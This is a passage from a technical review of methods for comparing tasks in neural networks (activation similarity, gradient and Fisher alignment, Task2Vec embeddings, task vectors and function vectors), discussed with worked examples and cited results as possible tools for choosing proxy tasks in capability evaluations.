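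These theorems are compatible with the elephant result, because the solutions whose activations Braun and colleagues could shape almost at will carried information irrelevant to the task, which minimality is meant to exclude. Strong alignment allows matching units to differ in scale, and one network may contain several copies of a unit that occurs once in the other. Either difference changes RSA and CKA scores, so Yamins and Nayebi conclude that ordinary RSA and CKA can be low for networks whose units match perfectly. They propose removing the redundant part before computing the scores. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, individual units match inside the components of each layer but not in the residual stream, where many researchers collect activations. The residual stream is the running total to which the layers add their results.

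Even if all its assumptions hold, the theory applies to two networks that solve the same task, whereas an evaluator has one network and two tasks, and does not know whether the network can solve the target task. The theorems do not rule out a single network solving two hard tasks with separate sets of units. For networks trained on different tasks, Yamins and Nayebi point instead to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that such networks come to resemble each other because their data describe the same world. They note that support for the hypothesis is mostly empirical so far, and that the similarity it predicts is much lower.

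## Comparing gradients

Comparing gradients relates more directly to training than comparing activations does, because each training step moves the model's parameters against a gradient. It requires only one model, and each task gives a vector over the same parameters, so the two tasks' inputs don't have to be paired. But the evaluator needs good answers as well as inputs for both tasks, because the loss can't be computed without answers. For a dangerous task, this means having examples of the task being done successfully.

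### One training step

Let θ be the list of the model's parameters, L_A and L_B the average losses on tasks A and B, and g_A and g_B the gradients of those losses at θ. A training step of size η on task A changes the parameters to θ − ηg_A. Over a short enough distance, the loss on B changes by the inner product of its gradient with the displacement, so

L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

Suppose the model has only two parameters, with g_A = (3, 4), g_B = (4, 3) and η = 0.01. The inner product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the step on A changes the loss on B by about −0.24. A step of the same length on B would change that loss by about −0.25. The cosine, 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, is the ratio of these two changes. In general, the cosine is the first-order improvement on B from a step on A, divided by the largest such improvement possible with a step of the same length. If it is negative, training on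 A makes the model worse at B.

The formula also works for the one-unit network that repairs and reports faults. Its two gradients have an inner product of 0.0625, so a step of 0.1 on the repair task should lower the report loss by 0.00625. The actual decrease is 0.00617.

The small difference comes from curvature, which the formula leaves out. The next term in the expansion is ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, where the matrix H_B contains the second derivatives of B's loss. In the two-parameter example, if the loss on B has the same second derivative c in every direction, this term is 0.00125c. It is negligible when c = 1, but cancels the predicted gain when c = 192. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the gradients change between them, so the inner product at the start strictly predicts only the first step's effect. Like an RSA score, the inner product is also the same from A to B as from B to A.

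Researchers who train one model on several tasks at once used these quantities before anyone applied them to capability evaluations. PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes another task's gradient. For example, if a third task has the gradient (4, −4), whose inner product with g_A is −4, PCGrad replaces g_A with (3.5, 3.5), which is perpendicular to (4, −4). A 2021 method for finding task affinity groupings takes trial steps on one task, measures how the losses on the others change, and uses the results to decide which tasks to train together.

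### Fisher information and Fisher alignment

An average gradient loses information when the gradients of a task's examples point in different directions. If half of the examples have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), the average is zero and its cosine with any other vector is undefined, even though the task depends on the first parameter and not on the second.

Fisher information preserves this. It is the average outer product of the per-example gradients, F = E[g gᵀ], a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. In the example, F has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same outer product. Fisher alignment is the cosine similarity between two tasks' Fisher matrices,

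A(i, j) = ⟨F_i, F_j⟩ / (‖F_i‖ · ‖F_j‖),

where ⟨F_i, F_j⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum equals E[(g · g′)²], the average squared inner product between the gradient g of a random example from task i and the gradient g′ of a random example from task j.

Squaring the gradients removes their sign, so Fisher alignment doesn't show whether training on one task would help or harm the other. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the tasks are sensitive to the same directions in parameter space. If every example of one task has the gradient (1, 0) and every example of another has (−1, 0), each step on one task undoes a step on the other. The cosine of their average gradients is −1, but their Fisher alignment is 1.

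Fisher information can be computed using the correct answers from the data or answers sampled from the model's own predictions. With sampled answers, the expected gradient of the log-likelihood is exactly zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the derivative of a constant is 0. The average gradient then can't be used to compare tasks, but the second moment is usually not zero. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, ran into this problem with an early measure that combined activations and gradients. They computed one table of similarities between inputs from the activations and another from the gradients, then multiplied the two entry by entry. To keep the gradients from averaging to zero, they flattened the model's predictions by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling.

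A full Fisher matrix for a large model is too big to store, so researchers often keep only the diagonal, as Task2Vec does to build task embeddings. The diagonal measures how sensitive a task is to each parameter on its own. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the common assumption that different tasks rely on different parameters. Across 15 tasks in two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, most of the parameters that mattered for one task also mattered for others, and some mattered for all 15. The paper suggests that language models have a set of basic abilities that they combine for each task.

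A shared Fisher diagonal is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Suppose that every example of one task has the gradient (1, 1) and every example of another has (1, −1). Both diagonals are (1, 1), so by this test the tasks share all their parameters. But their Fisher alignment is 0, and to first order, training on either task would not change the loss on the other.

### Identical activations, perpendicular updates

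The tasks in that example differ in their gradients. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that one cannot in general predict such a difference from the activations, at least for the output layer of a network. This layer multiplies the final activation vector a by a matrix W to give a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. Let y be a vector with 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct word's probability, and its derivative with respect to the scores is the error e = p − y.

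Each entry of W multiplies one activation and contributes to one score, so its derivative is the product of that activation and that score's error. The whole gradient is thus a table of every activation times every error. For two examples with activations a and a′ and errors e and e′, the inner product of the gradients is

g · g′ = (a · a′)(e · e′).

If the errors are perpendicular, the gradients are too, however similar the activations are. Suppose the activation is a = (1, 2) in both tasks and the vocabulary has four words. The model chooses between words 1 and 2 in the first task and between words 3 and 4 in the second, and the probabilities cover only the two allowed words. If the model gives each allowed word a probability of 0.5, and the second of the two is correct, the errors are (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). The activations have an inner product of 5, but the errors have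 an inner product of 0, so the gradients are perpendicular.

The theorem generalises this example. For any similarity score that depends only on activations, there are two tasks that have identical activations but a Fisher alignment of 0 at the output layer. Their score is the same as that of a task compared with itself, whose Fisher alignment is 1. So no formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment, and Sweeney shows the same for RSA. Any other measure based only on activations has the same limitation.

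The gradients' being exactly perpendicular depends on keeping the two sets of answer words separate. A language model normally spreads its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has four words, each with a probability of 0.25, and the correct word is word 1 in one task and word 2 in the other, the errors are (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). Their cosine is −1/3, so with equal activations, training on either task makes the model worse at the other. The Fisher alignment is the square of this cosine, about 0.11, so it loses the minus sign that shows the conflict.

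Sweeney also splits Fisher alignment at the output layer into three factors:

A(i, j) = S(M_i, M_j) × S(Γ_i, Γ_j) × ρ.

Here M is the average outer product of a task's activations, Γ is the average outer product of its errors, and S is the cosine similarity between two such matrices. The third factor, ρ, is defined to make the product exact, and it depends on which activations occur with which errors.

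The coupling between activations and errors can matter as much as the other two factors. Suppose half the programs in each task are faulty and half are correct, and the two kinds have perpendicular activations. In the first task, faulty programs produce errors on words 1 and 2, and correct programs produce errors on words 3 and 4. In the second task, the reverse holds. The activation factor and the error factor are both 1, but every gradient in the first task is perpendicular to every gradient in the second, so ρ and the alignment are 0.

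Real networks show the same problem to a lesser degree. For 40 pairs of transformer image models, the product of the first two factors had a correlation of −0.34 with the exact alignment, so ignoring ρ tended to reverse the ranking. CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the exact alignment on the same pairs. For ResNet-50, an older design, the product's correlation with the exact alignment was 0.98.

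### Choosing training data for Llama-3.1-8B

To use the measure on a language model, Sweeney had to avoid the large matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and word pieces, so Γ alone would take about 61 GiB per task. Sweeney's estimator, FisherSketch, replaces the Fisher matrix with 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 KB. To compute each number, it assigns a random plus or minus sign to every activation and every error, then adds up the signed activations and the signed errors separately. It does this twice, multiplies the four sums together, and averages the product over the task's examples. The inner product of two tasks' lists has the right expected value, but the cosine is only approximate. On the image transformers, the rank correlation between this cosine and the exact alignment was 0.79.

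The main experiment tested how well each method could predict which training data would help most with a given kind of text. Sweeney built 100 text domains and, for each target, picked 24 others at random as candidate sources. He fine-tuned the model on each candidate and measured how much better it predicted the target, as a fraction of the improvement from training on the target itself. He then used each method to pick the best of the 24.

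A second experiment held the activations fixed by changing only the answer words, for example from Yes and No to True and False. It used three datasets of questions about short texts, and every prompt ended with "The answer is". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations just before the answer were the same for every choice of words. Each of the nine runs had six choices of answer words, and for a given choice, each method predicted which of the other five was the best to train on.

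| Best source chosen (Sweeney) | 100 text domains | Changed answer words |
|---|---|---|
| FisherSketch | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| Errors alone | 41.3% | 72.2% |
| Activations alone | 46.3% | 20% |
| Similar initial loss | 28% | not reported |
| Random choice | 4.2% | 20% |

On the text domains, the full measure was no better than activations alone. When they missed the best source, both still achieved about 98.4% of the transfer available from it. The 100 domains were slices of eight datasets, with 12 or 13 from each, so the task was easier than the number of domains suggests. If the best candidate always came from the target's own dataset, a method that recognised the dataset and then guessed among its slices would be right a little over 40% of the time. Much of the measured accuracy could therefore come from telling datasets apart, such as film reviews from news articles.

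The answer-word test demonstrates the theorem more cleanly. Transfer varied sharply with the choice of words, and the activations gave no information about it. Errors alone predicted transfer slightly better than the full measure, as expected when all the useful information is in the errors.

This result is awkward for an evaluator, however. The questions were the same whichever answer words the model used, and so was everything the model computed before answering. If the capability is understanding the text and working out the answer, all six versions of the task share it completely. The measure correctly found that training on one version might help little with another, but it was picking up differences in the answer words rather than in capability.

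Format also strongly affects comparisons at the output layer. If a biology test and a history test are both multiple choice, with the correct answers spread evenly across A, B, C and D, and a model gives each letter a probability of 0.25, the error factor between the tests is exactly 1. The error factor between the biology test and a written biology laboratory plan would be much lower, because the plan uses thousands of different words, so the biology test would look more similar to the history test than to biology work.

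Sweeney states that the three-factor identity applies only to the output layer and requires the tasks to share a set of outputs. The measure extends to other layers, where the gradient is a sum over all the positions in a text. Estimates for such layers in image models had rank correlations of 0.994 to 0.998 with the exact alignment. This confirms that the estimator is accurate, but not that the alignment of inner layers predicts transfer. For models with different outputs, Sweeney found that gradient measures from inner layers were not consistently better than CKA. The results also depend on the model's training state, so an evaluator would have to recompute them for each new version.

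### Do the tasks need the same inputs?

In their molecular study *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) claim that gradients show how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training inputs. A proxy task and a dangerous target task normally share none, so the claim, if true, would rule out most uses of gradients for choosing proxies.

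Each task in the study is to predict a molecular property, such as whether a drug causes a particular side effect. A small graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, turns each molecule into a vector. A separate output component for each task then makes the prediction. Zhang and Cheng computed the cosine between the tasks' average gradients for the shared part of the network. They then checked whether these cosines matched the correlations between the tasks' correct answers on molecules measured for both tasks. The overlap between two tasks is the number of molecules measured for both divided by the number measured for either.

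In a dataset of 27 side effects and 1,427 compounds, where every compound had a label for every task, the match was very close (r = 0.94). The researchers then split the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer and fewer of them. The correlation stayed above 0.65 with more than about 40% overlap, but with less than 30% it fell below 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. A fitted curve was steepest at 29.7% overlap.

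Part of this drop occurs because the correlations between the correct answers, which serve as the benchmark, become less reliable with fewer shared molecules. In Zhang and Cheng's breakdown, this accounts for half of the decline. The benchmark also favours shared inputs. Correct answers enter the gradient through the error, so tasks with similar answers for the same molecules will tend to have similar gradients. To address the concern about circularity, Zhang and Cheng report a correlation of 0.63 on synthetic tasks with known relationships. A more independent test compared the cosines with the benefit of training on two tasks together and gave a correlation of 0.71.

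The claim also rests on a proposition that gradients from separate samples carry no information about how the tasks are related, on the grounds that they are independent once the model's parameters are fixed. A model with one parameter shows why this doesn't follow. Let its output be w·x, with w = 0 at the start and the loss ½(w·x − y)². The gradient for one example is then −x·y. In task A the correct answer is y = x, and the examples are x = 1 and x = 2, so the average gradient is −2.5. Task B uses x = 3 and x = 4. If B has the same rule as A, its average gradient is −12.5, and if it has the opposite rule, y = −x, its average gradient is 12.5. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is therefore positive when the rules match and negative when they are opposite, although the tasks have no input in common. Drawing separate samples makes the sampling noise independent, but both gradients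 still depend on the rules of the tasks.

Zhang and Cheng acknowledge that their formula for the 30% threshold assumes the gradients from unshared molecules are uncorrelated noise, and that this assumption may fail when tasks cover systematically different molecules. In their data, a panel of 21 kinases, a type of protein that many drugs target, is an exception to the threshold. The average overlap was only about 20%, yet the gradients matched the yardstick with r = 0.67, slightly better than the 0.65 on a toxicity dataset with complete overlap.

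Their explanation is that overlap on the panel ranged from 5% to 60%, and that pairs with high overlap produced the correlation. This is plausible, since a family of four related kinases with about 50% overlap had a correlation of 0.92, although four tasks make only six pairs. Computing the correlation for the low-overlap pairs alone would test this directly. High overlap does not guarantee a strong correlation, however. In a dataset that combined toxicity with how the body absorbs and processes drugs, every task covered the same compounds, but the correlation for pairs with one task of each kind was only 0.23 and not significant.

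Sweeney's experiment also counts against strictly requiring the same inputs for both tasks, because the measure often found the best source even though the domains had largely different texts. But a weaker version of the requirement is probably right. When two tasks have different inputs, their gradients also differ because of subject, format and length, and a single cosine cannot separate these effects from that of the capability. An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving both tasks the same inputs, such as the same faulty programs to repair and to report. This is not possible when the proxy is a written exam and the target is work at a laboratory bench. Gradient comparisons would need a control task that matches the target in everything but the capability, just as activation comparisons do.

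### Image tasks and chemical models

Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTaskonomy*, compared gradients with measured transfer across a wide range of tasks. They studied BAGEL, a model that can both produce images and answer questions about them, and asked whether training it to produce images would improve its answers. Building on PCGrad and the work on task groupings, they hypothesised that transfer is greater when training to produce images and training to answer questions would change the model's parameters in similar ways.

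They began with pairs of tasks that pose the same problem on the same input. In one pair, the model sees an image cut into shuffled pieces and must either draw the restored image or write the correct order of the pieces. The gradients of the two versions were most similar in the normalisation parameters that rescale activations before each layer's attention step, especially in the early layers. The researchers therefore used only these parameters, a tiny part of the model, for the wider comparison.

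That comparison used 19 image-producing tasks as sources and seven question-answering capabilities as targets. Ge and colleagues trained each source model on about 50,000 examples of one image task and then on 50,000 question-answering examples, while a baseline model had only the second stage. They measured the gradients before any of this training. Averaged over the sources, capabilities with more similar gradients also gained more over the baseline (r = 0.795), but this correlation is based on only seven points. Across all 133 source-target pairs, the correlation was 0.529, so gradient similarity accounted for about 28% of the variation in transfer.

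This correlation is respectable, given that the measurement was taken long before the end of training and the derivation strictly covers only one step. Part of it may come from differences between the capabilities, though, since some benefit from many sources. Twelve of the 19 image tasks significantly improved counting, for example, but none significantly improved reading text. An evaluator choosing among proxies for a single target needs to know the correlation within that one capability, which could be weaker.

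The transfer results suggest that descriptions of tasks are an unreliable guide to which tasks help with which. Training on restoring shuffled images raised accuracy on questions about two-dimensional order by 6.8 percentage points, as one might expect. Training on filling in missing parts of images raised it by 7.2 points, although the questions do not involve missing parts.

Transfer also depended on the training procedure. For the pairs with identical inputs, adding image data steadily increased the gains when the model trained on images first and answers second, but not when it trained on a mix of both from the start. The model starts with the same gradients in both cases, so the initial cosine similarity between the image and answer gradients cannot predict this difference.

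The same pairs can be used to check whether failure at one task implies failure at the other, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. After training on both versions of the shuffled-image problem, the model gave the correct order in text for 88.2% of the images it had restored correctly and 64.3% of those it had failed to restore. In a second pair of tasks, about ordering views at different zoom levels, the corresponding figures were 90.9% and 86.7%. Two tasks can therefore be poor proxies for each other on individual examples, even when they share the same input and underlying problem and their gradients agree in at least part of the model.

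Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, obtained a negative result with a different gradient measure, the Principal Gradient-based Measurement. It is a distance between the gradients of a model's initial training and those of a new task, and a smaller distance should mean better results after fine-tuning. The researchers trained models to predict hidden parts of molecules written as strings of symbols. They saved versions at regular intervals during this training, computed the distance for each version, and fine-tuned the versions on 36 tasks of predicting molecular properties. The distance did not reliably predict the results of fine-tuning. It also changed in much the same way for all the tasks, while the results varied from task to task.

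Sagawa and Kojima suggest that the measure depends on a false assumption, that the direction of the initial training points towards a good solution for the new task. When they plotted the parameters of the last layers in two dimensions, each fine-tuned model lay close to the version it had started from, and the solutions for different tasks and starting points were spread out. This explanation is tentative because a two-dimensional plot can hide a lot. They also tested which version of one model is best for a task, whereas Ge and colleagues and Sweeney tested which training task is best for a target. A measure could fail to identify the best version of a model and still be useful for choosing a training task. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate models on a small sample of the new task instead, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities often cannot do this.

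### Tasks the model has mastered

A gradient describes what a model still has to learn, while a capability evaluation measures what it can already do, and the two can differ completely. Even a gradient comparison that predicted transfer perfectly would therefore not measure capability.

If a = 0 in the one-unit network and b and c stay at 0.5, the network cannot detect faults, so it fails at both repair and report. Both tasks then have the gradient (−0.5, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1 even though the network has neither ability. Once the network has fully learned both tasks, the cosine is undefined.

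A language model's gradient rarely reaches exactly zero, but it becomes small on tasks the model does well. With two possible answers and a probability of 0.5 for the correct one, the error is (−0.5, 0.5). At a probability of 0.99 it is (−0.01, 0.01), which is 50 times smaller. The cosine ignores length, so it doesn't show that a gradient is small. A small average gradient may be mostly noise from the choice of examples, and in a space with very many dimensions two independent noise vectors are usually close to perpendicular. Two tasks the model does well could then look unrelated even if it uses the same components for both.

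The few remaining mistakes also dominate the measurement. Suppose that the model gives the answer marked correct a probability of 0.99 on 98 of 100 questions and 0.05 on the other two. If the activations are of similar size, each example contributes to the Fisher matrix in proportion to the squared length of its error, so the two failures account for 99.5% of the total. The matrix therefore describes what the model finds difficult if those two questions are ordinary hard ones, but little more than errors in the test if their marked answers are wrong.

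Using the model's own predictions as labels makes the decline less steep. When the probability of the preferred answer rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average squared error falls by a factor of about 25, compared with 2,500 with the data's labels if that answer is correct. Influence functions also use gradients, but weight them by the inverse Hessian (the inverse of the loss's curvature), which changes how much each direction counts.

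A more direct remedy is to differentiate the strength of the correct answer instead of the loss. In the fully trained one-unit network, with a = b = c = 1, the gradients are (1, 1, 0) for repair and (1, 0, 1) for report. Their cosine is 0.5, compared with 0 in the network with separate units. The neural tangent kernel, a standard tool in the theory of neural networks, uses derivatives of this kind. They show which parameters the model's current answers are sensitive to, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. But they describe only the effects of very small parameter changes, so they may not reveal a second component that takes over when the first one fails.

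## Task embeddings

A task embedding represents a whole task as a single vector. This vector has the same number of dimensions for every task, so researchers can compare thousands of tasks by distance and find a new task's nearest neighbours without training a model for every pair. An evaluator might hope to use these distances to find the harmless tasks closest to a dangerous one, but how useful that is depends on what the distances predict.

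### Measured transfer as the yardstick

Task embeddings are usually judged against measured transfer between tasks. In Taskonomy (2018), Amir Zamir and colleagues measured how well knowledge carried over between 26 vision tasks, ranging from classification to 3D reconstruction, all defined on the same kind of images. They used the results to arrange the tasks in a hierarchy, with arrows from good source tasks to the tasks they help.

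One can write such a measurement as the relative change in test error,

D(a → b) = (error on b after training on a first − error on b alone) / error on b alone.

If training on task a first lowers the error on task b from 20% to 15%, then D(a → b) = −0.25. D(b → a) can be quite different.

The drawback is that filling in the table takes many training runs. A complete table for 26 tasks has 26 × 25 = 650 entries, each of which needs at least one run, and every new task adds a row and a column. A table for 1,460 tasks, the size of the collection described next, would have more than two million entries. To fill in the row and column for a dangerous task, an evaluator would have to train models to do that task.

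### Task2Vec step by step

In *TASK2VEC*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) replaced the pairwise measurements with one computation per task. They measured every task with the same model, called a probe network. Their probe was ResNet-34, an image model already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each task, they replaced the network's last layer, which turns internal features into an answer, and trained the new layer on the task's labelled examples while keeping the other parameters fixed.

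They then computed the Fisher diagonal for those other parameters and averaged its entries within each filter, a group of parameters that responds to one visual pattern. The embedding therefore has one number per filter, regardless of how many classes the task has.

Because a task may have few examples, Achille and colleagues estimated the Fisher information indirectly, by finding how much random noise can be added to each filter before the loss rises much. If a filter can take a lot of noise, it matters little to the task. With very few examples, the estimate falls back to a default called the trivial embedding. An evaluator with only a handful of examples of a dangerous task would therefore get a vector that contains little information about that task.

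Some filters have large values for every task, and they would dominate a plain cosine, much as the shared component of activations does before centring. For example, if the embeddings of two tasks are (100, 1, 3) and (100, 3, 1), their cosine is 0.9996. Task2Vec first divides each entry by the sum of the two tasks' entries for that filter, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75, 0.25), with a cosine of 0.71. The symmetric Task2Vec distance is 1 minus this cosine, or 0.29. If the two embeddings differ only by a constant factor, such as three, the distance is 0, so a uniform difference in sensitivity alone doesn't separate two tasks.

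Transfer has a direction, however, and a broad, difficult source task often helps more than a narrow one that resembles the target more closely. The asymmetric version therefore subtracts a bonus for complexity:

d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − α · d_sym(a, trivial),

with α = 0.15 in the main experiments. Suppose a narrow source is 0.10 from the target and 0.20 from the trivial embedding, and a broad one is 0.15 from the target and 0.60 from the trivial embedding. Their scores are 0.07 and 0.06, so the broad source comes out slightly ahead. The formula can't represent every kind of asymmetry, because the difference between the two directions depends only on how complex each task is. It has no way to express that one task helps another for reasons particular to that pair.

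*Fisher Task Distance and Its Application in Neural Architecture Search* (Le, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) makes the asymmetry specific to each pair of tasks. Le and colleagues train one network on task a and another on task b, compute the Fisher diagonal of both on b's data, rescale each diagonal to sum to 1, and compare the square roots of the entries. The distance is 0 if the network trained on a is sensitive to the same parameters as the one trained on b. They report results similar to Taskonomy's with less computation. But their method requires training a network on each task, which a fixed probe was meant to avoid, and the distances change with the network's design.

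### What Task2Vec predicted

Achille and colleagues embedded 1,460 tasks, such as distinguishing rodent species or recognising a garment's material. The study took about 1,300 GPU hours, including training 156 models and 4,100 classifiers to check the predictions. For the species tasks, distance between embeddings agreed well with distance in the biological family tree. The length of the embedding vector also correlated with task difficulty.

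The clothing tasks all use the same photographs and differ only in the labels the model must predict. An embedding made from average activations grouped them in one cluster with no clear structure, as expected from Sweeney's theorem that activations alone cannot distinguish tasks that differ only in their labels. Task2Vec separated the tasks and placed recognising jeans near recognising denim and ripped clothes.

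Task2Vec also avoids the problem in Sweeney's answer-word test, where changing the answers from Yes and No to True and False affected the measure. Task2Vec trains a new last layer and measures only the parameters before it, so renaming or reordering the answers does not change the embedding.

The main test was to choose a starting model for a new task from a collection of experts, which are models already fine-tuned on particular tasks. For each choice, the table shows the increase in error relative to the best expert, so an increase of 10% would turn an error of 30% into 33%. The species test used 50 tasks, and the mixed test used 26 experts and 50 tasks from all the datasets.

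| How the expert was chosen (Achille and colleagues) | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always the general ImageNet model | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Symmetric Task2Vec | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Asymmetric Task2Vec | +10.0% | +29.2% |
| Model2Vec | +6.8% | +27.8% |

Model2Vec adjusts each expert's position on the map using its measured results on other tasks. The asymmetric distance performed nearly as well without those results. But on the species tasks, choosing the expert trained on the most similar task worked worse than always using the general model. Achille and colleagues suggest that experts trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well. An evaluator who picked the nearest harmless task on a symmetric map could make the same mistake.

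The map also depends on the probe. With VGG-13, an older network, the asymmetric distance led to an increase of 38.0% on the species tasks, compared with 10.0% for ResNet. An evaluator would want to use the model under evaluation as the probe, since the question is about that model. But the experiments tested only which training helps with a task, not whether failure on one task implies failure on another.

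### From images to text and molecules

Vu and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2020 and used the embeddings to predict how closely language tasks were related. They also tried a simpler embedding, the average text representation over all of a task's examples. Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, compared both with vectors learned during training, on 101 classification tasks with RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards. A shared component used each task's vector to adjust the model to that task. Average accuracy was 79.7% with learned vectors of only 32 numbers, 69.9% with vectors from average text representations, and 67.5% with vectors from Fisher information. This experiment tested how well a vector can steer shared training, and a vector that does poorly at that could still predict transfer.

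Computing the Fisher diagonal usually takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. It also requires data, which developers often don't publish with a model. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) found in *Fishers for Free?* that a running average left over from training can often replace the Fisher diagonal. Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, keeps this average of each parameter's squared gradient to adjust the size of its steps. In six tests covering five uses of the Fisher diagonal, the running average performed about as well as the diagonal itself and better than methods that used neither.

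The two quantities still differ in ways that could affect task comparisons. Fisher information squares each example's gradient and then averages, while Adam averages the gradients in a batch and then squares. Suppose one parameter's gradient is equally often 1 and −1, and another's is always 1. The Fisher diagonal is (1, 1). With random batches of 64, Adam's average is about (1/64, 1), or (1, 64) after multiplying by the batch size. Adam's averages therefore give extra weight to parameters on which the examples agree, though this effect shrinks as training converges and the average gradient approaches zero. They also include gradients from earlier versions of the model. With the default setting, about 37% of the weight falls on gradients from more than 1,000 steps back. Adam's averages are available only for tasks the model has trained on, so they save no work on a dangerous task that developers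 have deliberately avoided.

Task2Vec failed when Zhang and Cheng applied it to 12 molecular toxicity tasks. They compared the similarity of each pair of tasks with the correlation between the tasks' correct answers. Over the 66 pairs, Task2Vec similarity had a correlation of 0.03 with this benchmark, compared with 0.65 for the cosine between average gradients. Using the full Fisher matrix didn't help (−0.08). Zhang and Cheng caution that Task2Vec was designed for images and relies on a probe network trained on ImageNet, and that they did not try to adapt it to molecules.

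The benchmark also doesn't measure transfer, and it suits average gradients better than Fisher information, which doesn't show whether two tasks conflict. But that limitation probably explains little of the failure, since Zhang and Cheng report that 97% of the pairs in toxicity data had positive gradient similarity. The result is better evidence that embeddings need to be checked before they are used in a new field than that Fisher embeddings contain no information about molecular tasks.

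### Weight differences after fine-tuning

Another way to represent a task is by how training on it changes a model's parameters. If θ₀ is the model's parameters before fine-tuning and θ_A is its parameters after fine-tuning on task A, the task vector is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. Some researchers also use "task vector" for vectors made from activations. After one step of gradient descent, the task vector is the gradient multiplied by minus the step size, so the cosine between two task vectors equals the cosine between the gradients. After many steps, the task vector is the sum of all the updates.

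In the one-unit network that repairs and reports faults, the repair and report gradients initially have a cosine of 0.2. If we fine-tune one copy on repair and another on report, in very small steps until each is perfect at its own task, the task vectors are about (0.20, 0.33, 0) and (0.20, 0, 0.33), with a cosine of 0.27. Fine-tuning on repair also raises the strength of the network's reports from 0.50 to 0.60. As with gradients, the cosine is undefined for a task the network has already mastered.

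A language model's task vector is very large, with about 110 million entries even for BERT. Researchers can instead keep the model fixed, train a small addition to it, and use the addition's weights to represent the task. The addition can be an adapter (a few small layers inserted between the existing ones) or a learned prompt (vectors placed before the text as if they were words). But if two adapters start from different random values, their units don't correspond, just as in separately trained networks. Comparing their weights directly therefore requires the same starting point or a shared set of coordinates.

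The 32-number vectors from Sileo and Moens have shared coordinates because one adapter serves all 101 tasks, which makes it possible to test whether tasks keep the same neighbours when training is repeated. When they retrained the model and compared each task's ten nearest neighbours between runs, the overlap was 26% for tasks about emotion and between 10% and 20% for the other types. Overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, so these figures correspond to about two to four shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about one for random lists.

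The same task could end up in different positions even within a single run. Sileo and Moens gave each task three vectors with different starting values and measured how often a vector's ten nearest neighbours included another vector for the same task. The rate was 62% for grammar tasks and 30% for tasks about whether statements are factual, compared with 1% for random positions. Training therefore finds real structure, but a task chosen as a proxy because it was the nearest neighbour in one run would often not be the nearest in the next.

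### Function vectors

All these embeddings describe what training would change, or did change. Function vectors instead come from a model that performs the task without further training. If a prompt contains several solved examples, such as words followed by their opposites, a language model will often continue the pattern. Subtracting the model's average activation on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with them gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a new input can make the model do the task with no examples in the prompt. A function vector can therefore be tested by its effect on the model, unlike an embedding that only gives a task's position relative to other tasks.

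In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether similar function vectors have similar effects. The study used 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, past tenses and spelling words backwards, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, or wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template using 15 prompts with solved examples and 15 without, then tried it on the other seven templates. This gave 56 ordered pairs of templates for each task and model, and 4,032 in total. "Transfer" in this study means the accuracy of a vector taken from one wording of a task and used on another wording of the same task, not how training on one task affects performance on another.

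The vectors often transferred well between templates. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, those for plurals had an accuracy of 0.85 on their own template and 0.89 on the others. But the cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well they transferred. With all tasks pooled, the correlation between cosine and transfer ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. The task a pair came from explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. A vector's accuracy on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

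Nadaf calls a pair of templates dissociated if the vectors have a cosine above 0.80 but the transfer accuracy is below 0.40. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.80, the share that were dissociated ranged from 35% to 78%:

| Model (Nadaf) | Mean transfer between styles of wording | Dissociated share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.66 | 42.3% |
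| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.64 | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.48 | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.44 | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.42 | 77.6% |

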